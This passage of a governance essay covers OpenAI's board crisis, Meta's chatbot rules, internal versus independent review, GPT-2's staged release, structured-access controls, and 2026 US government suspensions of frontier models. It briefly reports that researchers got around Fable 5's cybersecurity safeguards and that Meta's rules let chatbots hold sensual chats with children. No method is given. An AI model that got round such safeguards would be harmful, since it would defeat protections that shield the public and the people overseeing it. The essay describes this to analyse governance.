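Within days, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board stepped down and brought Altman back, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered to hire them all. Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to get a chance to sell some of their shares. The board gave way, and Altman returned after five days. Toner and McCauley left the board.

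The letter is weaker evidence of support for Altman than the number of signatures suggests. Campbell signed it because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who did not sign, said there had been pressure to sign. But the directors only needed to know whether the company could survive without its staff, and the signatures were enough to show that it could not.

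The directors also made mistakes. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for OpenAI, found that they had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. According to the findings quoted in *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, they moved quickly and did not warn key stakeholders, conduct a full inquiry or give Altman a chance to respond. A board that had prepared its case and explained it to employees might have kept more of their support. Even so, the legal right to dismiss a chief executive gave the board little power once the staff could follow him to the company's largest investor.

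### When reviewers approve the harm

In August 2025 Reuters published details of Meta's internal rules, more than 200 pages long, on what its chatbots could say. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them. The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and produce false medical information.

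These reviewers could have refused, at least formally, and nobody seems to have bypassed them. Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were mistaken and inconsistent with the company's policies. Meta removed those passages only after Reuters asked about them, and it did not revise some of the other passages Reuters had raised.

Reuters did not establish why the staff had agreed. They may have missed a few bad examples in a very long document, or wanted chatbots that people would enjoy talking to, or thought mainly about whether Meta would be breaking the law. A stronger veto would not have helped in any of these cases, because the staff who would have held it saw nothing they wanted to stop. An outsider, such as a child psychologist, would probably have objected to the passage about children at once. But Meta had not published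 the rules, so outsiders could object only if Meta or a leaker showed them the rules.

### Less time and fewer human reviewers

A company can also keep its review process but have people do less of the reviewing. For years, Meta's human risk assessors had to approve changes to its apps before they reached users. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team itself would then confirm that it had met them. Human reviewers would still assess some projects, but no longer most of them by default.

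Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. But according to the documents, it was also considering automating decisions in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Former employees told NPR that product managers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them mainly on how quickly they launch products.

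Automation doesn't necessarily weaken review, because assessors who spend less time approving trivial changes have more time for dangerous ones. Microsoft also assigns requirements automatically for ordinary generative AI releases. The danger at Meta is that a team eager to launch now supplies the answers that determine how much scrutiny it gets. NPR's report is evidence that Meta removed a check, but it described a plan and so doesn't show whether users were harmed.

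Deadlines can weaken a review without any change to the rules. In spring 2024 some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks so that the company could release GPT-4o in May. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, according to a Washington Post story in the Sun Journal. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The staff could still report a dangerous result, but they had less time to find one.

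### Is review without independence only advice?

Critics of self-regulation could cite all these cases. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies should not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough. They point out that food and drug manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products, and they want independent bodies to help set safety thresholds and check whether a model has crossed them.

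Reviewers who aren't independent of the company can still bind the people below management if management backs them. Microsoft's reviewers are employees, for example, but a product team can't treat their refusal as mere advice. Such reviewers have much more trouble binding the executives who control their jobs and budgets, and those executives make the most consequential decisions.

An effective check on executives needs independence, reliable information and a power it can use without destroying the company. None of the bodies in these cases had all three. The members of Axon's board and Google's council worked elsewhere, but they couldn't block the companies' decisions. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they didn't trust what he told them and couldn't keep the staff.

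Defenders of internal review reply that insiders see more, act earlier and prevent harms that never become public. They are right that insiders know things an outsider would miss. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) tested this at a startup with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. They derived 14 requirements from the European Union's AI Act and asked the developers how to meet them. The developers used knowledge of their daily work that a governance officer alone would have lacked. But they prioritized requirements that helped users or their own development work, and saw those meant for verification as box-ticking.

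This was one small company preparing voluntarily for rules that did not yet bind its products, so frontier labs may differ. Still, the pattern is unsurprising, because insiders are good at finding problems they already want to fix but have less reason to produce records that an outsider could use to expose their failures. Those records matter most when safety and sales conflict.

The claim about timing is also partly right. Reviewers with inside access can ask for a change before launch, while it is still easy to make, but they don't have to be employees. Axon gave its outside experts access to the drone proposal before the public saw it. When they resigned in protest, and had little reason to flatter Axon, they said they believed they had helped persuade the company to keep facial recognition out of its products and withdraw a tool for collecting social media data.

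Those two decisions, like the sales that Microsoft refused, support the claim that review prevents harm the public never sees. Quiet refusals go unreported, so the public record probably makes internal review look worse than it is. But companies can keep their failures quiet too. Microsoft took more than three years to confirm publicly what it had tested in India, and the public learned about Meta's chatbot rules only because Reuters obtained them. We therefore can't assume that most unpublished cases are successes.

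On balance, companies should keep their internal reviewers but should not make the final decision on the most dangerous releases. Medicine already divides the work this way. Manufacturers test their devices, and the Food and Drug Administration decides whether they may sell them. Rost rates accountability under that system as strong. A similar body for AI would need enough expertise to question a lab's tests, and it would delay some harmless products. Similarly, McCauley, who had served on OpenAI's board, told the court that governance failures there were a reason for stronger government regulation.

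### What staff can do

Employees who think that review has failed can protest together, resign or report the problem to someone else. Protest works best when the company can't easily replace the protesters. But it doesn't always help the reviewers. Google's staff brought down an advisory council, and OpenAI's staff helped defeat the directors who were trying to oversee their chief executive. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked for the "tools" to slow down, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Persuading a single employer would not have been enough to achieve this.

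Resignation draws attention, but it removes someone who might have objected next time. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, left in May 2024. He said safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" and that management had not given his team the resources it had promised. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then disbanded the team and Leike joined Anthropic. The nine Axon members had more success, perhaps because they left together over a single announcement that the company could easily suspend.

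Leaving can also be expensive. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and they could lose their vested shares if they refused. Kokotajlo refused when he resigned in April 2024, risking about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After Vox revealed these agreements, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that it would drop the clause and release former employees from it.

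An employee who stays can report a concern to the directors, but that too has risks. Aschenbrenner wrote a memo warning that OpenAI's defences against espionage were inadequate, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. By his account, OpenAI's human resources department gave him a warning for sharing it. The company later fired him, and he was told that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, the official reason was that he had leaked information. OpenAI told the New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, but colleagues who believe his version will hesitate to write to the board.

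In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, Kokotajlo among them, published a letter asking for better options. They wanted companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

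All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Joshua Achiam, a colleague who shared their concern about AI risk, objected to the last demand. He argued that it would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgment, which could be dangerous, and would damage the trust that had let them discuss risks openly. The signatories accepted that staff should use an anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed. But the employee and the company may well disagree about whether that process has failed.

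In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company, although one of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, because much of his savings was in OpenAI shares. Other staff talk to journalists, as employees did about the rushed tests of GPT-4o. Whistleblower laws have traditionally protected people who report illegal conduct, so they offer little help to someone who thinks a lawful release is too dangerous.

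## What does a lab control when it releases a model in stages?

After a lab's reviewers approve a release, the lab still has to decide how much of the model to release, to whom and how quickly. OpenAI made these decisions in public with GPT-2 in 2019. It could only hold back the model's files, so it controlled little beyond its own timing. Labs have since learned to keep the files and give access to the model in stages, which gives them much more control as long as nobody else has an equivalent model.

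### GPT-2, February to November 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper along with the smallest version of GPT-2, but withheld the training code, the dataset and the full model's 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. It had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. OpenAI estimated that the full model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and could do badly on technical ones. The abuses it feared included misleading news, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right.

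In May OpenAI released a larger version and began calling the approach "staged release". It paused between versions to give people time to study each one, discuss its implications and see what happened after its release.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
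| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how much demand there was for good uses, and whether anyone was already misusing the smaller model. It also asked how soon others would publish something equivalent, so its schedule depended partly on its rivals from the start.

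OpenAI shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with outside researchers before publishing them. It announced that it had four main partners by August. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after someone had fine-tuned the model.

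Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the result measures what a human and the model can do together. OpenAI said in August that findings like this made it more cautious. By November it had the credibility scores in the table, and the small difference between the scores of the two largest models made it more inclined to release the largest.

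Those two reactions are compatible, but the second has the same weakness as judging releases by marginal risk. The last step added 0.19 points, while the total increase from the May version was 0.84.

OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but thought this too unreliable to use alone. Suppose a website receives a million posts written by people and 10,000 written by machines, and the detector misclassifies 5% of each. It will catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 50,000 human ones. At 99.9% accuracy, the minimum OpenAI thought a working system would need, it would wrongly flag 1,000 human posts. OpenAI also found that text from larger models was harder to detect. It published the detector to help researchers, though this also helped anyone trying to evade it.

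The Middlebury researchers showed that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadism, Marxism and anarchism. OpenAI found people discussing the model's potential for spam and phishing but no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. By November other developers had released larger language models, but OpenAI said it had kept to its staged release plan to give future developers a complete example to study.

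### What the critics said

Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the partial release a publicity stunt. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 made the charge easier to believe, because the company had briefed selected journalists under embargo, according to The Next Web, and let reporters try a program that most researchers could not.

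Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, replied that the designers of Twitter and Facebook had not considered how they might change public debate, and that "now we're paying the price" (quoted in Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019)). Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, gave a different defence in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He said AI researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and OpenAI was making one because none existed. This is a good reason to practise on a fairly harmless model, but not to alarm the public about it. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had adopted a staged release for a news-writing model called Grover, applauded OpenAI's gradual release but questioned the fanfare.

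A more practical complaint was that OpenAI had made independent research harder. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, told VentureBeat that withholding the model hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious people from reproducing it. Others pointed out that language models were the best available tools for detecting their own output, so withholding them might most hinder the people trying to detect generated text.

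OpenAI gave a few partner institutions access to the withheld model. For everyone else, it published about 250,000 samples of text for each model size and sampling method. Researchers could use these samples to train a detector, but not to find out what happens when someone fine-tunes the withheld model.

Critics also doubted that withholding GPT-2 would work. Sam Bowman of New York University called it a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed research without making anyone safer in the long run. OpenAI had scaled up an existing method, so others could reproduce the model fairly cheaply. OpenAI replied that this was why it had raised the alarm. It thought holding back the weights would at least limit who could reproduce the model at first and give people time to talk.

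In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Hugh Zhang argued that secrecy was the wrong remedy for a technology that deceives people. In his example, Stalin could rewrite history with doctored photographs because few people knew that photographs could be faked. Photoshop later gave everyone the same power but did much less damage because everyone knew about it. The comparison fits a single fake story better than it fits spam, which does harm through volume even if readers know that machines write it. Zhang also suggested that if OpenAI did want a delay, it should commit to a release date. A fixed date would have reassured researchers that they would get the model, but it would have prevented OpenAI from waiting longer if its partners had found something alarming.

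### Two students and $50,000 of computing

In August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their own version at the same size. They were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they changed the code for Grover to match GPT-2's training objective. OpenAI's paper had explained that its dataset came from web pages linked on Reddit, so they gathered a similar collection. Training took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. Their model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried.

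OpenAI had withheld the code, the data and the weights, but its paper contained enough for the students to work out most of what was missing. They tried several times to contact its researchers with questions but could not reach them. They published the model because others could copy GPT-2 just as easily and because they thought it would help people detect generated text. In 2023 people were still downloading their dataset, OpenWebText, almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

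Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had trained another 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 earlier that summer. He reported in an *Addendum* to his account of the project that it matched GPT-2 in most technical details but performed significantly worse. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to publish it.

Leahy was not the only one to hold back. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet published a full-sized model. The start-up Hugging Face and Grover's developers had explicitly adopted staged releases of their own. OpenAI could decide when to release its own weights, but it could only try to persuade others to wait. Its control over the full-sized model ended when two students published their own version anyway.

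A lab that stages a release by date also has to guess how long to wait. Looking back in 2024, Clark wrote that people who forecast AI's harms have a poor record of judging when they will arrive, at what scale and how severe they will be (quoted in Willison, *GPT-2 five years later*, 2024). Meanwhile, the cost of reproducing a model keeps falling. By 2024, a programmer could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in an hour and a half for $20 (Willison, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, 2024).

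### Keeping the model and lending it out

In 2020 OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers and let approved customers use the model through an API, for commercial as well as safety reasons. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the general approach its name. Under structured access, a developer controls how users interact with a system, limiting what they can do with it and preventing them from escaping those limits by altering or reproducing it.

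Laboratories that make DNA to order already work this way. A customer sends a sequence, the laboratory checks that it isn't dangerous, and the customer receives the DNA without using the machine that makes it.

GPT-2's release was not structured access by Shevlane's definition, because OpenAI was choosing which information to disclose, and no amount of information about a dual-use technology allows only the good uses. The small version of GPT-2 was worse at writing fake news because it was worse at every task. Microsoft researchers had the same problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes gave offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. This made it useless to people who couldn't replace the code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot, including its offensive replies.

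*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the release options in six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's website or app, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. At most levels, the developer can also choose whether to admit everyone or only selected people.

Staged release is hard to place on this scale because it moves a model along it. GPT-2 started near the closed end and ended as a downloadable model. A developer that has not released the weights can also move a model back toward the closed end.

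### The levers

As long as only the lab holds the weights of Heron, the hypothetical frontier model from earlier, it can choose who uses the model and which abilities each group gets. Google, for example, made a celebrity-recognition feature in its image-analysis service available only to some customers.

The choice of early users also affects what the lab learns. Researchers who want to keep their access may hesitate to publish embarrassing results, and the lab may prefer people it expects to be friendly. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users instead. OpenAI picked its four partners for GPT-2 itself, although they did report unwelcome findings.

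A lab gains little from choosing its users if it doesn't know who they are. A lab that asks only for an email address and a password can close an account, but the banned user can open another the same day. Checking passports or employers makes this harder, but it also excludes honest people who lack the required documents. An approved user can still share a password or let someone else watch the screen.

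Usage limits restrict how much each account can do. If Heron's lab allows 500 requests a day, the limit seriously hinders a spammer who needs a million different emails, but not someone who needs one good answer about a pathogen. Limits also slow down a rival collecting Heron's answers to train a copy, which researchers call model stealing.

Filters examine requests and answers. A lab can train Heron to refuse certain questions, or have a second model read each answer and block the dangerous ones. Customers can add their own filters. For example, a company that built a mathematics tutor on GPT-3 could send a few sample exchanges with every question, showing the tutor declining to discuss anything but mathematics, in the hope that the model would follow the pattern.

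Filters often can't detect what an answer will be used for. Solaiman notes that software may fail to distinguish consensual sexual images from non-consensual ones. Similarly, a program that probes a network for weaknesses looks much the same whether the network's owner or an attacker asked for it. Labs therefore combine filters with identity checks and relax the filters for people they trust. Anthropic, for example, offers one underlying model to the public as Claude Fable and to approved organisations as Claude Mythos.

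A lab that monitors use over time can notice patterns that no single request would reveal. One polite email asking a customer to confirm an account number looks innocent, but 5,000 of them addressed to different pensioners look suspicious. Shevlane points out that a lab could also notice if a business customer's narrow chatbot was gradually turning into a general one. But the lab sees only what passes through its own servers, so a careful criminal can split a job among several labs so that each sees only a harmless part. Monitoring also takes some privacy from honest users, although technical methods can reduce how much.

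A lab can also limit use by contract. OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe, such as picking keywords out of a passage, those it prohibited, such as spam, and those it would judge case by case, such as writing social media posts. A company with a product to protect will probably obey these terms, but a fraudster using a stolen credit card will ignore them. Contracts can also cover downloaded models. In 2019 researchers from Microsoft, Google and IBM created licences that forbid harmful uses. But a developer who can't see how people use the model has to discover a breach by other means and then go to court.

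Finally, the lab can withdraw access. It can block one user, remove an ability that proves dangerous, or take the whole model offline. OpenAI could not reverse any stage of GPT-2's release. Withdrawal gets harder as use spreads, because hospitals and software companies may depend on the model and the lab depends on their payments. This is one of the better arguments for starting with a small group of users, since withdrawing the model would then disrupt fewer people.

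#### Who controls the lab?

The same controls let a lab favour its partners, shut out critics and protect its profits. Shevlane accepts that developers with commercial interests may make bad decisions about access, and suggests that governments or independent bodies set the rules, much as laws ban shops from selling alcohol to children.

He also argues that publishing a model doesn't distribute power as widely as it seems to, because everyone can use the model without having a say in how others use it. And some tools mostly help people who are already powerful, since an employee can't use workplace surveillance software to monitor the boss.

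This argument is persuasive about surveillance but less so about research, where someone with the weights can test a lab's claims without asking permission. Shevlane responds that outside researchers could send their analysis tools to the lab, which would run them on the model and return the results. That would help if the lab agreed, but the lab would still decide which questions researchers could ask.

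### How a lab loses control

The simplest way for a lab to lose these levers is to publish the weights, but it can also lose them through a leak. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before publishing the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version appeared. Because the company already planned to publish them, the leak only shortened the delay.

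Meta lost more control with its first LLaMA language model. In February 2023 it offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. Meta had chosen its users carefully, but any of them, or anyone with access to their files, could pass the weights on. Solaiman, whose paper appeared that same month, had warned that limiting downloads to selected people is technically unreliable, because researchers share files and the developer can't watch them all. Limiting downloads still makes access harder for casual users until the first leak.

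A thief who breaks into a lab's servers can do the same damage without any researcher's help, and may keep the theft secret. If a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service stole Heron this way, the lab might go on checking its customers' passports for months while the people it most wanted to exclude ran the model themselves.

Even if a lab keeps its weights secure, a rival can publish an equally capable model, and a determined user can then avoid the lab's filters and identity checks by using that model instead. This gives labs a reason to watch each other's release plans, and sometimes to release first. OpenAI put GPT-3 behind an API in 2020, partly for safety reasons. In an October 2022 email to the board, its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed publishing a model with roughly GPT-3's abilities that people could run on their own machines, "before Stability or someone else does".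 Altman thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. The email became public in Musk's lawsuit, and Willison (2026) reproduces it.

#### Removing the knowledge first

A lab that expects to lose control of a model can try to make it less dangerous beforehand. One approach Shevlane describes is to train the model so that it never learns certain dangerous abilities. For example, a lab that plans to publish a model's weights could remove material about cyberattacks from the training data.

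This may not remove the ability completely. Breaking into a computer draws on much the same skills as writing and repairing software, so a model that has never read about attacks may still be able to work some out. Removing enough material to prevent that would probably make the model worse at ordinary programming.

This kind of removal has an advantage over a filter, because a user can't switch it off. Someone who wants the missing knowledge has to find the material and train the model on it, much as the Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 on extremist writing. That takes some skill and money, which will deter many people. Those who go ahead can do it on their own computers, where the lab can't stop them by closing an account.

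## Who decided how the strongest models of 2026 were released?

A lab that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone, so a government with power over the lab can make the lab do so. The US government used that power in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its strongest model to the public. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

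| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview went to selected partners only | Anthropic |
| June 9 | Fable 5 went to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners | Anthropic |
| June 12 | Both models went offline for everyone | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals; Anthropic then disabled all access |
| June 26 | Mythos 5 returned for more than 100 US organisations | The government |
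| June 26 | GPT-5.6 went to about 20 companies | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returned for the public | The Commerce Department, by lifting its controls the day before |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 went to the public | OpenAI, after the government agreed |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 went to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations | Anthropic; any government role is not public |

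### Anthropic chooses the first users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. The company thought the model too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding software weaknesses, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let security professionals strengthen their defences before attackers had similar tools. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

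For these two months, Anthropic decided whether to hold the model back and who could use it. On June 9 it judged its safeguards good enough for a wider release. It gave Mythos 5 to its existing partners and released Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to the public. If a Fable user asked about a high-risk subject in biology or cybersecurity, an older model usually answered instead. In Anthropic's early data, at least 95% of sessions never used the older model.

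According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours testing these safeguards before the launch. Federal officials therefore knew a good deal about Fable 5 before the public could use it, but they had no settled procedure for telling a company to wait.

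### The order of June 2

The White House had been trying to create a procedure since the spring. Some officials wanted the government to get first access to new models but no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month the White House abruptly postponed an executive order on the subject. President Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2 (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

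The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. If the lab that built Heron, the hypothetical frontier model, wanted to take part, it would go through four steps:

1. The lab asks whether Heron is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of what Heron can do in cybersecurity.
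2. If Heron is covered, the lab gives the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The lab and the government together select trusted partners who get Heron early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.
4. The lab releases Heron more widely.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, not before the public does, and the order sets no limit on the partners' head start. The benchmark tests only cybersecurity, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would probably not be covered. Because the benchmark is classified, a lab can't reliably tell in advance whether its model will cross the threshold.

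Nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for releasing a model. An analysis in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. The order also has no penalty for companies that stay out. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note by Levi, Ridgway and other lawyers at Skadden, warned that these companies might still be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

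The order creates no new power to stop a release, but it leaves intact every power that federal agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

### The export-control directive

On June 12, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Export controls restrict who may receive sensitive goods, software or technology, and giving a foreign national access inside the United States may count as an export. The directive was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

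The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Better identity checks would have helped only partly, because many companies had built the models into their own software, which their foreign employees could use without logging in to Anthropic.

Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. Anthropic said the directive did not explain the security concern in any detail. It objected that a narrow weakness should not lead to the recall of a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases industry-wide.

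Anthropic later tested how much the weakness added to what people could already do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same software flaws. If so, the weakness added little risk, and taking Fable 5 offline did little to stop an attacker who could use one of those models.

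Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government has not given the public comparable evidence for its own conclusion. It is also easier to call a weakness minor after two weeks of testing than on the day it is reported. An official who hears of a gap in the safeguards around the strongest hacking model available has a reasonable case for suspending it briefly while experts investigate. The case for suspending it without a written explanation is much weaker, because the company can't fix a problem nobody has described to it.

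The government may have asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily before issuing its directive. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, resisted these requests. If that is right, Anthropic could refuse the requests but had to follow the directive.

### How Anthropic got its models back

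On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, and restoring it first makes sense if the main concern is who uses the model. Anthropic had also released Mythos to a short list of trusted users in April, but this time the government approved the list, and the foreign members of Glasswing had to wait.

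The Commerce Department lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day, almost 19 days after it had gone offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government when it announced the return of Fable 5:

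- to give designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff to help with the testing
- to tell the government quickly about serious weaknesses and patterns of misuse
- to set aside staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic did not describe these as conditions for lifting the controls. It said they included new proposals and work it was already doing, and it had collaborated with the government on testing before release for nearly two years. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said only that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The new filter is the clearest change that followed from the directive. It is hard to tell how much of the rest Anthropic would have done anyway.

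The Commerce Department has its own AI testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, they examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If this account is accurate, the department had suspended a model whose original safeguards its own experts rated highly. The testers may not have finished when the directive went out, but a procedure for getting their assessment first might have avoided or narrowed the suspension.

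### OpenAI waits for approval

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release the model openly, but on June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 companies instead.

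OpenAI said publicly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. Sharing a list would have left the choice with OpenAI, but if officials approved each customer, they had taken over one of the main decisions in a staged release, even though OpenAI still ran the servers.

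OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation, according to Fortune (2026). But in its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, the company objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including those who defend computer networks. The Information reported that Altman told employees a limited preview was the best way to reach a wide release as soon as possible. The government agreed to a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone the next day.

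OpenAI may have cooperated because it had just watched the government take a rival's models off the market. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says OpenAI certainly took note, and the timing and Altman's explanation are both consistent with this. But OpenAI was already discussing its plans with officials and might have agreed to a 13-day delay without any threat. It also had government contracts and an upcoming stock market listing, which gave it other reasons to avoid a quarrel.

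### A framework that only participants can read

A White House official said in early August that the framework was complete. On August 4, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House did not plan to publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people officials briefed.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. This makes the test results more relevant, but it also means the government sees a model only after its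 training and any early use inside the lab.

Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross jointly lead the reviews, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Because no single agency runs the reviews, a lab that wants to contest a decision may have trouble finding out who made it.

The government has not published a list of participants, and attending a briefing does not mean a company has joined. In late August the NSA's deputy director declined to say which companies had (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Before the framework existed, OpenAI had shown officials GPT-5.6, and Google had given them early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it announced on July 21. Anthropic had promised expanded access for future models. These are good reasons to think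 the three leading US labs cooperate, but they don't show what the framework has changed.

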